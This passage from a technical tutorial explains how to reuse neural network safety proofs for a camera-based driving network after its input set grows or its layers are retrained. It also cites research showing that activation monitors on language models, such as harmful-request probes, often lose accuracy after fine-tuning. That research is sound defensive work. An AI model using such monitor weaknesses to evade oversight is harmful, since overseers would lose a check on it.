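Plain interval arithmetic now gives the same answer as the exact solver. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) applies a similar idea to proofs that split the input set into pieces. When the set changes, the method keeps the old split and recomputes only the pieces that have moved beyond their old limits. For a small network that predicts human motion, with the input set split into 250 pieces, this cut average computation time from 11.2 to 2.4 seconds.

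Strips help less when there are thousands of inputs. Each strip is thin in one direction but spans the full range in all the others, so its bounds may be almost as loose as those for the whole region.

### Proposition 2: rebuilding until the new region fits

Often only a few neurons in the second layer fail the test. Suppose the example network has another second-layer neuron, $n_5 = \text{ReLU}(n_1)$, which passes $n_1$ on. Its stored range is $[0, 3]$ and its true range is now $[0, 3.1]$, so Proposition 1 fails.

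Under Proposition 2, the engineers can continue by building new regions $S'_1, S'_2, \dots$ for the larger input set. After each layer $j$, they check whether every value in $S'_j$ leads into the old region $S_{j+1}$. If so, they can stop, because the old proof covers the rest of the network.

Suppose the third layer computes $q = \text{ReLU}(n_4 + n_5)$. The old chain gave $q$ the range $[0, 12 + 3] = [0, 15]$. The new region has $n_4$ in $[0, 6.2]$ and $n_5$ in $[0, 3.1]$, so $q$ is at most 9.3, well within the old range. The engineers' more precise bound on $n_4$ more than offsets the growth of $n_5$.

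The new regions have to come from a sharper method than the old ones, or the old ones need some slack. With plain interval arithmetic both times, a larger input set could never give a smaller interval, so the new regions would fit only where the intervals did not grow, for example because a ReLU cut off the growth.

Research on image classifiers gives some idea of how often a new region fits inside a stored one. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, first verified robustness to small noise on all pixels of an image, then looked at arbitrary changes to a patch of 2 by 2 pixels. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the patch's region lay inside the stored one in 61% of cases at the first layer and 83% at the fifth. They suggest that the share rises because regions become less precise as they pass through the network and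 because similar images produce increasingly similar values in later layers.

How often a new region fits into a stored one depends heavily on how the network was trained. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, tested each network on 750,000 sets of changed pixels. In one digit network trained for provable robustness, 98.6% of the new regions fitted into a stored one. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, none did. The choice of layer also affects the rate. For a digit network trained against attacks, it was 0.5% with the layers used in earlier work, and 88.7% when a short trial run chose the layers and the number of stored regions. When regions rarely fitted, the failed comparisons slowed verification by up to 14%.

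Das and colleagues trace many of the failures to ReLUs that can switch between active and inactive. The new region can fit inside the stored one only if every neuron whose weighted sum can take both signs in the new region can also do so in the stored region. A stored region that accommodates many different inputs therefore leaves many ReLUs able to switch, which makes it harder to prove anything from that layer on.

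These rates are probably optimistic for domain enlargement, because $D_{in} \cup \Delta_{in}$ always contains $D_{in}$, whereas the new regions in both studies did not have to contain the old ones. Checking $\Delta_{in}$ separately removes this disadvantage.

### Building in slack

Engineers can prepare for new inputs during the first proof. Fischer and colleagues enlarge each stored box to roughly the largest size for which the remaining layers still provably give the right answer. If the output stayed provably correct with $n_4$ as high as 13, the engineers would store $[0, 13]$ instead of $[0, 12]$, and even the loose bound of 12.4 would fit.

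Wei and Liu enlarge the input set instead. In their small example, the current inputs lie in $[-5, -1]$, but they verify $[-6, 0]$. The output then lies in $[0, 12]$, inside the permitted range of $[-2, 12]$. When the inputs later move to $[-6, -1]$, comparing the end points shows that the new interval lies inside the verified one, so the proof still holds. In the motion-prediction test, adding this method reduced the average time from 2.4 to 1.3 seconds. However, the share of sampled inputs that they could verify fell from 100% to 97%, because larger regions have looser bounds.

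### Proposition 3: a limit on how far the output can move

Proposition 3 uses only the distance between the new inputs and the old ones. If every new input lies within $\kappa$ of some verified input, its output lies within $\ell\kappa$ of an output that the first proof covered. The engineers widen the old output region $S_n$ by $\ell\kappa$ on every side. If the widened region is still inside $D_{out}$, the property holds.

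In Cheng and Yan's example, the range of each of two inputs grows from $[1, 2]$ to $[0.99, 2.01]$. The new point furthest from the old input region is a corner, at a distance of $\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.014$, which they round up to $\kappa = 0.02$. The Lipschitz constant is 100, so the output can move by at most $100 \cdot 0.02 = 2$, and the old output range $[1, 8]$ becomes $[-1, 10]$. The property still holds because the safe range is $[-10, 10]$, though the new upper bound equals the safe limit.

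The calculation can also run backwards. The old outputs came within 2 of the upper limit, so the network tolerates any new input within $2/100 = 0.02$ of the old set. Wei and Liu give the general formula. If the safe outputs satisfy the inequalities $c_j^T y < d_j$, the permitted distance is

$$\min_j \; \min_{y \in S_n} \; \frac{d_j - c_j^T y}{\|c_j\|\,\ell}.$$

Engineers can work this out once, at the end of the first proof. After that, they only need to measure the distance for each new batch of inputs. In the motion-prediction test, adding this check cut the average time from 2.4 to 1.4 seconds without reducing coverage.

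The weak point is the Lipschitz constant. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, as Syed and Hu (2025) explain in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. The most popular substitute finds the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a change in that layer's input, and multiplies these factors together. For the part of the network that computes $n_4$ in the first example, this gives about 9.9, although the true constant is about 4.5. The error tends to grow with depth, because the change that one layer stretches most rarely comes out in the direction that the next layer stretches most. For ten layers with a factor of 3 each, the product is $3^{10} = 59{,}049$.

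In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025), the product was about $3 \times 10^{10}$ for a 30-layer test network with only five inputs, while the slope at the centre of the region studied was 0.0015. With a constant that large, practically no new input would meet the condition in Proposition 3. The paper's method computes a constant valid only within a given region, and for very small regions this constant came close to the slope at the centre. To use such a constant here, engineers would need a region that contains both the new inputs and the old inputs nearest to them.

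Sampling the slope at many points takes less computation but cannot support a proof. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that CLEVER, a method of this kind, often gives tight estimates but no formal certificate, since a steeper slope may lie between the samples.

A short tail is a better case than a 30-layer network, but the permitted distances can still be tiny. Xu and Sivaranjani also tested a digit network with three hidden layers, which they had trained to respond smoothly. Its product was about 236. With the same margin of 2, new inputs could lie at most 0.008 from the old ones.

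### One image can widen many ranges

In these small examples, one or two inputs grow by a known amount. For a camera network, the input to the proof is usually the list of cut-layer values, which may have thousands of entries. Cheng and Yan tested their approach on a one-tenth-scale car whose network computes a waypoint from an image of 224 by 224 pixels. They left the convolutional layers out of the verification, largely because of the limits of verification tools, and bounded each neuron after these layers by its smallest and largest recorded values, plus a buffer. When a new image produced values outside these bounds, they widened the bounds.

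A single photograph taken at dusk may push hundreds of neurons out of range. If it exceeds 300 ranges by 0.01 each, its distance from the old region is $0.01 \cdot \sqrt{300} \approx 0.17$, compared with 0.014 in the example with two inputs. With a Lipschitz constant of 100, the output could move by 17 instead of 1.4, and Proposition 3 would fail even though no single neuron had changed much.

Widening all 300 ranges to include the one image also adds every combination of the new extremes with the old values, and any of these combinations can produce a counterexample. The risk is greatest when the new images are far from the old ones, as in a first drive through a construction site at night.

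For distant images, it makes more sense to keep the old box unchanged and draw a second, smaller one around the new values. The old proof still holds, and the engineers verify the second box separately. The monitor would accept a frame that lies in either box.

None of the three propositions shows that the characterizer works on the new images, so people have to label these images and compare their labels with the characterizer's output before anyone relies on the larger region.

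### Which check to try first

The costs differ so much that it pays to begin with the simplest checks:

1. Run the network on the new images. If a right bend produces a forbidden output, no proof can succeed, and the network needs retraining.
2. Compare the new ranges with any larger region that the first proof already covered. This takes two comparisons per neuron.
3. If a certified Lipschitz constant is available, compare the distance to the new inputs with the permitted distance (Proposition 3).
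4. Run bound propagation on the new inputs and compare the result with the stored region at each layer. If nothing fits, check the final output as well, because it may be safe even if every stored region is too small.
5. Solve the first two layers exactly (Proposition 1).
6. If only some neurons pass, continue from the tighter ranges, layer by layer (Proposition 2).
7. Verify the whole tail again over the larger set.

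The last step may take only seconds for a small tail, so the engineers can go straight to it. Reuse is worthwhile when the remaining layers take a long time to verify and the new region fits at an early layer. A match at the second of seven layers saves at most five sevenths of the work, compared with at most one seventh at the sixth. Until one of these steps succeeds, the proof covers only the old region, and the monitor should continue to warn about everything outside it.

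## Carrying a proof over to a retrained network

Engineers have to retrain a network if it gives a forbidden output on a new image, and they may retrain a safe network to make it more accurate. Usually they fine-tune it, continuing the training in small steps so that each weight changes only slightly. But the old proof refers to the old weights, so it does not cover the new network, however small the change.

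The other problem that Cheng and Yan pose is about this case. The engineers have proved that a network $f$ with layers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ gives safe outputs on the verified set $D_{in}$. Fine-tuning replaces these layers with $g'_1, \dots, g'_n$, which form a new network $f'$. The monitor may also have found new inputs $\Delta_{in}$ in the meantime. The question is whether

$$f'(x) \in D_{out} \quad \text{for every } x \in D_{in} \cup \Delta_{in}.$$

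Propositions 1 to 3 don't apply to a retrained network, because they assume that the network has not changed. Propositions 4 to 6 give conditions under which parts of the old proof still help verify the new network.

### Proposition 4: checking each new layer against the old regions

The first proof left a stored region $S_i$ for each layer. Proposition 4 says that the new network is safe if its layers still respect these regions:

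- The new first layer maps every input in $D_{in} \cup \Delta_{in}$ into $S_1$.
- Each new layer after that maps every value in $S_i$ into $S_{i+1}$.
- The new last layer maps every value in $S_{n-1}$ into $D_{out}$.

Each check involves only one layer and doesn't depend on the others, so $n$ computers can run all $n$ checks at once. If the regions are boxes, the checks are also simple, because interval arithmetic is exact for a single layer.

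A network with one neuron per layer shows how this works. The input $x$ lies in $[0, 1]$, the three layers multiply by 3, 2 and 1, and the output must not exceed 8. (All values are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing.) The engineers stored the regions $[0, 3.5]$ and $[0, 7.5]$, which are somewhat larger than necessary. The table gives the largest value in each check:

| Check | Old weights 3, 2, 1 | New weights 3.1, 2.1, 1.05 | New weights 3.1, 2.2, 1.05 |
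|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, at most 3.5 | $3 \cdot 1 = 3$ | $3.1 \cdot 1 = 3.1$ | $3.1 \cdot 1 = 3.1$ |
| Second layer, at most 7.5 | $2 \cdot 3.5 = 7$ | $2.1 \cdot 3.5 = 7.35$ | $2.2 \cdot 3.5 = 7.7$ (fails) |
| Output, at most 8 | $1 \cdot 7.5 = 7.5$ | $1.05 \cdot 7.5 = 7.875$ | $1.05 \cdot 7.5 = 7.875$ |

With a middle weight of 2.1, every check succeeds and the proof carries over. With 2.2, the second check fails because it starts from 3.5, the upper end of the stored region, although the first layer never produces more than 3.1. The network is still safe, since its largest output is $3.1 \cdot 2.2 \cdot 1.05 \approx 7.16$.

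### Slack as a budget

The stored regions in this example accept any weights up to 3.5, 2.14 and 1.06, so the first weight can grow by about 17% and the other two by about 7% each. This room comes from the gap between the old network's largest output, which is 6, and the limit of 8. The three growth factors always multiply to the same number:

$$\frac{3.5}{3} \cdot \frac{7.5}{7} \cdot \frac{8}{7.5} = \frac{8}{6}$$

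The engineers therefore have a fixed amount of slack, which they divide among the layers when they store the regions. If they had stored the exact ranges $[0, 3]$ and $[0, 6]$, the last weight could have grown by a third, but any increase in the first, such as from 3 to 3.1, would have failed the first check. An even division, with regions of $[0, 3.3]$ and $[0, 7.27]$, would let each weight grow by 10%. The weights 3.1, 2.2 and 1.05 would then pass.

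Real layers have many neurons, and the budget doesn't divide this neatly, but slack in the stored regions still leaves room for the weights to change. Engineers who expect to fine-tune a network should therefore store larger regions than the first proof needs. They can also use the regions to guide the retraining. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, penalise weights that push neurons out of their stored ranges, and widen ranges that turn out to be too tight. When they taught two image classifiers new classes, their method preserved all 50 properties they had verified, and ordinary retraining preserved none. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute a set of permitted weights before retraining starts, much like the limits 3.5, 2.14 and 1.06 here, though they tested this on image and text benchmarks,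 not on driving.

### Repairing a chain with one broken link

If only one region fails, Cheng and Yan try to repair the chain instead of starting again:

1. Replace the region that failed with a larger one that contains everything the new layer can produce.
2. Push the larger region forward through the next new layers.
3. Stop as soon as the result fits inside a stored region. The checks from there to the output have already succeeded.
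4. If nothing fits before the output and the output is not provably safe either, find out whether any real input reaches the part that step 1 added. If none does, the old region was large enough after all.

In the example with the middle weight of 2.2, step 1 widens the second region from $[0, 7.5]$ to $[0, 7.7]$. Only the output layer remains. If its new weight is 1.02, the output is at most $1.02 \cdot 7.7 = 7.854$, and the repair succeeds. If the weight is 1.05, the bound is $1.05 \cdot 7.7 = 8.085$, which is over the limit.

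Step 4 can still save the proof in the second case. The added part runs from 7.5 to 7.7, but on real inputs the second layer never exceeds $2.2 \cdot 3.1 = 6.82$. No input reaches the added part, so the old region still holds and the output stays below 7.875. In a real network this step can take a lot of computation, because it requires analysing every layer up to the broken link. If that link is near the output, the engineers may have to verify nearly the whole network again. If the break is at the first region and no later region contains the values that the enlarged one produces, they can't reuse anything.

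### Proposition 5: checking several layers together

Proposition 5 lets the engineers skip some of the stored regions. In a network with six layers, they might keep only $S_2$ and $S_4$, which leaves three checks:

- Layers 1 and 2 together map every input into $S_2$.
- Layers 3 and 4 together map every value in $S_2$ into $S_4$.
- Layers 5 and 6 together map every value in $S_4$ into $D_{out}$.

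These checks can also run in parallel. In the small example, checking the first two layers together gives a maximum of 6.82, which fits into $[0, 7.5]$, so the weights 3.1, 2.2 and 1.05 pass without a repair. (Cheng and Yan state the proposition for networks with at least four layers, but the argument is the same for three.)

Longer blocks also help when the stored regions come from a precise method. In the introduction's example, the neurons $a = \text{ReLU}(w + 1)$ and $b = \text{ReLU}(w)$ have the ranges $[0, 2.4]$ and $[0, 1.4]$, and linear relaxation proved that $y = a - b$ is at most 1.35. If the engineers store only these ranges, the box for $a$ and $b$ contains the point $a = 2.4$, $b = 0$, where $y$ is 2.4, so the check of the last layer fails even if no weight has changed. The first proof used a link between $a$ and $b$ that the stored box leaves out. A check that covers both layers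 recovers this link, because both neurons depend on the same $w$.

The drawback of merging layers is that each block has more undecided ReLUs, and checking a block that contains all the layers means doing a new proof from scratch. It therefore makes sense to start with single layers and merge neighbouring ones only where a check fails.

### Proposition 6: reusing a simplified network

Some proofs use a smaller network $\hat{f}$ in place of $f$. This works if $\hat{f}$ covers $f$, meaning that every output of $f$ on $D_{in}$ is also an output of $\hat{f}$ on $D_{in}$. If all those outputs of $\hat{f}$ are safe, so are those of $f$. Under Proposition 6, engineers can reuse the proof for the retrained network $f'$ without a new search if they show that $\hat{f}$ also covers $f'$.

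Cheng and Yan take the idea of the simplified network from Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, where the method shrinks a network by merging neurons in the same layer. It first splits each neuron into as many as four copies. Within each copy, all outgoing weights have the same sign, and an increase in the neuron's value always pushes the network's output in the same direction. The method can then merge neurons of the same type. For neurons with positive outgoing weights that push the output up, the merged neuron gets the larger of the two weights on each incoming connection and the sum of the two weights on each outgoing one. It therefore contributes at least as much to the output as the two neurons did together. In one step of the paper's example, with inputs that are never negative,

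$$8\,\text{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2) + 4\,\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2) \;\le\; 12\,\text{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2).$$

Suppose both inputs lie in $[0, 1]$ and the output must not exceed 50. The right-hand side is at most 48, which proves that the network on the left is safe. Now suppose fine-tuning changes that network to

$$8.1\,\text{ReLU}(3.9x_1 - 1.05x_2) + 3.8\,\text{ReLU}(2.2x_1 - 2.9x_2).$$

The incoming weights are still at most 4 and $-1$, and the outgoing weights sum to 11.9, which is less than 12. So the merged neuron still gives an upper bound, and the engineers only had to compare six weights to show this.

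The comparison would fail if the weight 3.9 were 4.01, even though the largest output would be only about 41. The merged neuron's weight of 4 comes straight from the old network, which leaves no margin for a larger one. The engineers could have rounded it up to 4.1 during the first proof, because the bound would have been $12 \cdot 4.1 = 49.2$, still under 50.

A coarser simplified network covers more retrained versions but is less likely to be precise enough for a proof. With a limit of 45, the merged neuron's bound of 48 would be too high, even though the original network never exceeds 40. The method of Elboher and colleagues would then split the merged neuron again. In their tests on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the simplified networks that finally settled a property averaged 269 neurons, a modest reduction from 310 in the originals. Their merging also gives only an upper bound, so checking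 a lower limit on the output, such as "no further right than this", requires a second simplified network or a few extra neurons that turn it into an upper limit.

If there are new inputs as well, Cheng and Yan suggest first showing that $\hat{f}$ covers $f'$ on the old inputs and then extending the proof about $\hat{f}$ with Proposition 1 or 3. This is sound only if $\hat{f}$ also covers $f'$ on the new inputs. Comparing the weights guarantees this as long as the inputs are not negative, but establishing the cover only on $D_{in}$ does not.

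### The experiment on a model car

Cheng and Yan tested the reuse of stored regions, but not of simplified networks, on their one-tenth-scale car. The car's network takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs a number $v$ between 0 and 1. The waypoint lies at horizontal position $224v$ and at a fixed height in the image, so the output determines only how far left or right the car should aim.

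The researchers first trained the network on CIFAR-10 images, enlarged to fit its input. They then replaced the last layer and trained the network on hand-labelled images of the race track. Then they fine-tuned it four times, each time starting from the previous version. The convolution layers, which the verification left out, stayed frozen throughout. All the versions therefore produced the same features for the same image, and the proofs could share one input region.

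The verifier ReluVal supplied lower and upper bounds for each neuron. Cheng and Yan cut the verified layers into two parts. When only the inputs had changed, they could stop if the first part still respected its stored region. After retraining, they had to check both parts, which they could do in parallel. The table gives the time as a share of the time for the original verification:

| Change | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
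|---|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs, same network | 5.27% | 0.72% | 0.16% | 1.34% |
| Retrained network | 37.52% | 4.19% | 4.68% | 8.52% |

Cheng and Yan write that incremental verification always took less than ten percent of the original time, but they acknowledge the first case, at 37.52%, as an exception. They explain that the first network was quick to verify, so cutting it into parts saved less time.

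The retraining figures also count only the slowest subproblem, as if they all ran in parallel. If there were only two subproblems, the total computation could be up to twice as large, or about 75% of the original in the first case and 17% in the fourth. Reverifying after retraining took 6 to 29 times as large a share of the original verification time as reverifying for new inputs did. This is plausible because new inputs leave the later layers unchanged, while fine-tuning can change every layer in the verified part of the network.

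The experiment is encouraging but small. The property held in all the networks, so the results don't show how much time engineers lose when a check fails and they have to repair the chain or start again. Cheng and Yan also don't report absolute times, which matter because reducing the work to 0.16% saves little time if the original proof takes a minute rather than a week.

### When only the tail changes

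A proof like the one for the Audi network depends on more than the solver's result. Cheng and colleagues defined the characterizer, the recorded feature set and the monitor on the values at the cut layer, so what survives depends on whether the retraining changes those values:

| Evidence | Only the tail retrained | Earlier layers retrained |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels for the images | Keep | Keep |
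| Characterizer | Keep | Retest, and retrain if necessary |
| Recorded feature set | Keep | Record again |
| Monitor at the cut layer | Keep | Rebuild or retest |
| Proof for the tail | Check with Propositions 4 to 6 or repeat | The same, once the characterizer and feature set are valid |
| Outputs on bends the characterizer misses | Run again | Run again |
| Bounds for fog, darkness and noise | Compute again | Compute again |
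| Error measurements for the closed loop | Measure again | Measure again |

If the engineers retrain only the tail, each image still produces the same cut-layer values. The characterizer therefore detects the same bends, the feature set encloses the same images, and the monitor gives the same warnings. The engineers would have to rebuild a monitor on a later layer, because that layer has changed.

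The last three rows depend on the network's output, which retraining changes in either case. One of these checks, which is easy to forget, is to run the new network on the training images of right bends that the characterizer misses. The guarantee of $1 - \gamma$ requires safe outputs on those images.

Cheng and Yan require safe outputs on the whole of $D_{in}$, so the propositions need a small adaptation before they can use a road condition. The chain can start from a box around the part of the feature set where the characterizer outputs 1. In the earlier example, where two features in $[0, 4]$ must add up to more than 6, each feature in the box lies between 2 and 4. Retraining the tail does not change this box, so the engineers can reuse it for every later version.

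All of this requires the earlier layers to stay unchanged. Batch normalization can change them even when the weights are fixed, because training software may keep updating its running averages. Running stored images through both versions can check this, since their cut-layer values should be identical.

### When earlier layers change

If the engineers retrain the earlier layers, the same photograph produces different values at the cut layer. Suppose the characterizer outputs 1 when two features add up to more than 3, and a photograph of a right bend gave the values $(2, 1.5)$ before retraining but gives $(1.6, 1.2)$ afterward. The sum is now 2.8, so the characterizer outputs 0 and the proof no longer covers this bend. The monitor gives no warning, because both values are still well inside their recorded range of $[0, 4]$.

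The solver's result remains mathematically correct if the tail, the characterizer and the feature set are all unchanged. There is still no list of feature values for which the characterizer outputs 1 and the tail's output is forbidden. But an output of 1 from the characterizer may no longer mean that the road bends right, so the result may no longer apply to roads that do.

Research on language models suggests that such shifts are common. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear classifiers on the inner layers of two language models to recognise conditions such as harmful requests, then changed the models and left the classifiers alone. The table shows how often a classifier's AUROC fell by at least 0.05:

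| Change to the model | Share of cases with a large drop |
|---|---|
| Quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) | 1–3% |
| Fine-tuning | 43–54% |

The risk also depended heavily on what the classifier had to recognise. Across all the changes, the share of large drops was 57% for personal data but only 8% for requests that the model should refuse. A good result for one characterizer is therefore weak evidence about another. These rates may not apply to driving networks, whose features and training are different, but they are a strong reason to retest every characterizer after fine-tuning. Engineers also often use quantization to fit a network onto a car's computer. It seems to do little harm to the classifiers, but it changes the neuron values slightly, so the recorded ranges still have to be checked.

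The retest has to use the characterizer's actual decision threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that after one language model update, the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases studied. For a characterizer, the most important number is the share of right bends it misses at its threshold.

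A reasonable procedure after such a retraining is:

1. Run all the labelled images through the new network up to the cut layer.
2. Test the old characterizer on the new values, including images that it has not trained on. If it misses more bends than before, train a new one.
3. Record the new feature set. If it fits inside the old one, the old set and its monitor can stay in use, provided that the monitor still warns often enough in unfamiliar conditions.
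4. Only then check the tail, with the stored regions if they still apply or from scratch if they don't.

The second step takes fairly little work because the labels, such as "right bend", still apply after retraining. It may also be possible to keep the old characterizer. In Duan's tests, classifiers retrained on the new features regained most of the lost performance, so the new features usually still contained the information in a different form. Duan also realigned the features by learning, from unlabelled examples, how the new values correspond to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though he counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70, and a characterizer needs to be much better than that. If the correspondence is linear, a verifier can easily include it in the proof as one more layer in front of the characterizer.

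### Freezing the early layers on purpose

The simplest way to preserve the evidence is never to retrain the early layers. However, *FROST-Drive* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most end-to-end driving systems train the whole network together, including the vision encoder, which turns images into features. The paper's own system used a frozen encoder and did better than one with a fine-tuned encoder on Waymo's dataset of rare driving situations. This advantage depended on using an encoder from a large vision-language model. A frozen encoder trained only on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, did worse than the fine-tuned one.

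At least one deployed system has a suitable structure. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes driver-assistance software from comma.ai in which a frozen network extracts features from the camera images. A second, small network reads the features from the last two seconds and outputs the desired curvature and acceleration. An update could change only this second network and leave the features unchanged.

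Freezing the encoder preserves the characterizer and the feature set only if the cut layer is no later than the last frozen layer. In the model car, the cut came directly after the frozen convolution layers, and the rest of the network was small enough to verify. In the system of Dong and colleagues, two transformer stages and a recurrent network follow the frozen encoder, and all of them are trained for driving. Cutting at the encoder's output would keep the evidence valid through every update, but the proof would have to cover all those later stages, including attention, which is still hard to verify. Cutting later would make the proof easier, but each retraining could change the features it depends on.

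## Choosing among newer methods for re-verification

Cheng and Yan keep a region for each layer and check the new weights against it. Later researchers have kept other parts of a proof, such as the way the solver split the problem into cases. Some prove a property for a whole range of weights before retraining begins. The table compares five of these methods:

| Method | What engineers keep | Changes it allows | Networks in the tests |
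|---|---|---|---|
| Split tree (IVAN) | The useful case splits from the old proof | New weights, same architecture | Digit and photo classifiers, aircraft collision avoidance |
| Stored conflicts | Combinations of ReLU modes that the solver ruled out | A narrower question about the same network | Digit and traffic-sign classifiers, spacecraft docking |
| Interval weights | An output range that holds for all weights in given intervals | Any weights inside the intervals | Human-motion prediction, an image classifier |
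| Certified weight region | A box of weights with a proved average accuracy | Any weights inside the box | Digit, photo and text classifiers |
| Proof templates | Enlarged regions at chosen layers | New input sets for the same network | Digit and photo classifiers |

None of these tests used a network that computes driving quantities from camera images. The traffic-sign classifier comes closest. The speed-ups may therefore be quite different on a driving network.

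### Starting from the old split tree

Branch and bound produces a tree. The root is the whole problem, each split divides a case into two, and the leaves are the cases the tool proved without splitting further. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool called IVAN that starts the new proof from the old tree.

In the earlier example, the output is $y = a - b$, with neurons $a = \text{ReLU}(w + 1)$ and $b = \text{ReLU}(w)$, and $y$ must stay below 1.2. The first bound, 1.35, was too high, so the tool split on $b$ and proved both cases. Suppose fine-tuning changes the output to $y = 1.05a - b$. Starting from scratch, the tool would get a bound of about 1.42 for the whole problem and have to split again. IVAN starts from the two cases in the old proof, where the bounds are now 1.12 and 1.05, both below 1.2, so the proof is complete.

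This shortcut is sound because every ReLU is either active or inactive, whatever the weights, so the leaves of the old tree also cover all inputs of the new network. IVAN computes each bound from the new weights and splits further where a bound is too loose, so an outdated tree can slow verification but can't produce a false proof.

Some of the old splits may have helped very little, and IVAN removes these:

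1. Verify the old network and store the tree, with the bound at each node.
2. Score each split by how much it improved the bound. The two cases usually improve by different amounts, and the smaller improvement counts, since the tool has to prove both.
3. Remove every split that scores below a threshold $\theta$. Keep only the subtree of the case whose bound was closest to the bound before the split, and move it up.
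4. Compute bounds for the new network at the leaves of the pruned tree.
5. Where a bound is too loose, split again, preferring ReLUs that worked well in the old proof.

For step 5, the tool gives each ReLU $r$ the score

$$H_{new}(r) = \alpha\, H(r) + (1 - \alpha)\,(H_{obs}(r) - \theta),$$

where $H$ is the solver's usual estimate of how useful a split will be, $H_{obs}$ is the average improvement in the old proof, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

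In the paper's four-ReLU example, verifying the updated network from scratch takes nine bound computations. Starting from the leaves of the old proof tree takes five, and pruning reduces this to three.

Ugare and colleagues measured the speed-up on five image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons, for properties that allow small changes to every pixel. A value below 1 means that IVAN was slower than a fresh proof:

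| Change to the weights | Speed-up, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 16 bits | 1.87–4.43 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 1.25–2.02 |
| Random change of 2% | 1.29–1.97 |
| Random change of 5% | 0.57–1.57 |
| Random change of 10% | 0.57–1.05 |

On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the speed-up was 9.5 times with 16 bits and 3.1 times with 8 bits. Most of the gain came from hard problems. In one case, pruning cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Easy problems took slightly longer, but this hardly affected the total time.

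The experiments did not include a fine-tuned network. Ugare and colleagues argue that randomly changing the weights by 2% alters a network more than practical updates do. But these percentages are only a rough guide, because random changes partly cancel out, while fine-tuning moves the weights together towards a goal. The experiments also compared the method with a verifier that solves linear programs on CPUs, so the gain over current GPU-based tools could be smaller.

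Giving a MILP solver, as used in the Audi study, the old solution as a starting point may not have a similar effect. Ugare and colleagues tried this with the commercial solver Gurobi and found no significant speed-up.

### Storing combinations that the solver has ruled out

Elsaleh and colleagues' verifier stores conflicts, which are facts about a particular network. In the original example, $y$ is always 1 when $b$ is active, so no input with $b$ active can reach the forbidden outputs, $y \ge 1.2$. The verifier stores "$b$ active" as a conflict and can skip that case in later searches.

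A stored conflict is guaranteed to remain valid only if the network is unchanged and neither the input set nor the set of forbidden outputs has grown. For example, the conflict still holds if only outputs of 1.5 and above are now forbidden, but not if the limit drops to 0.9, because an output of 1 is then forbidden. Retraining can also invalidate it. If the output becomes $y = 1.2a - b$, then at $w = 0.5$, $b$ is active and $y$ is 1.3. A verifier that relied on the old conflict would skip this counterexample and could declare an unsafe network safe.

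Some conflicts would remain valid after a change to the last layer. For example, $b$ can never be active while $a$ is inactive, since $a$'s weighted sum is always larger by 1. But the method stores only the combination of modes, not the reason it was ruled out, so engineers can't tell which conflicts are still valid. After any retraining, they should discard all the conflicts.

Within a series of questions about one network, the method works as follows:

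1. Load the conflicts from earlier questions that were at least as broad.
2. For each case, run bound propagation. If it rules the case out, store the combination of modes as a new conflict.
3. If the case is still open, pass its modes to a SAT solver, a program for true-or-false constraints. It may find that the case contains a stored conflict, or that the conflicts force further ReLUs into one mode.
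4. If the case remains open, split on another ReLU.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this to the verifier Marabou. In one test, they searched for the largest pixel change that a digit classifier tolerates, which takes many queries per image. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The new version finished 185 of 1,000 images within the time limit, and the old one finished 160.

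The gain was larger in a spacecraft-docking problem, where the networks being verified were safety certificates for a controller. Whenever a query took too long, the verifier split the input region in half and reused the conflicts it had already found on both halves. Reusing them reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speed-up, over the 491 queries that needed splitting.

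The task in the traffic-sign test was to find a set of pixels that is enough to determine the classifier's answer. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that the method could reuse. For these, the average final set shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, though the search often reached a small set sooner.

For a driving network, conflicts could speed up the first proof of each new version. If the recorded feature set is too large to verify at once, engineers can split it and carry the conflicts over to each part. They could also look for the widest ranges a runtime monitor may accept by starting with wide ones and narrowing them until the proof succeeds.

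### Proving a property for a range of weights

Wei and Liu prepare for retraining by replacing each weight with an interval. They then propagate bounds through the network, letting both the inputs and the weights vary. The resulting output range holds for every network whose weights lie inside the intervals, so after an update engineers only have to check that the new weights are still inside them.

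In the previous section's example, which had three layers of one neuron each, the intervals could allow every weight to grow by 10%. Deeper networks allow less growth per weight. If the same total growth, from 6 to 8, were spread evenly over ten layers, each weight could grow by only 2.9%. In a real network, the bounds also become looser as the intervals widen, so the permitted change may be even smaller.

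Wei and Liu tested the method on their motion-prediction network, which has nine inputs and four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The network continued to learn while it was running, and its weights changed by at most about 0.0005 at each step. The intervals were five times as wide as the largest such change. The table gives the average verification time per step and the share of sampled inputs for which the proof succeeded:

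| Layers that changed | Method | Time | Inputs proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | New proof | 11.55 s | 93.7% |
| All | Old input splits | 3.90 s | 93.7% |
| All | Old input splits and interval weights | 0.43 s | 93.1% |
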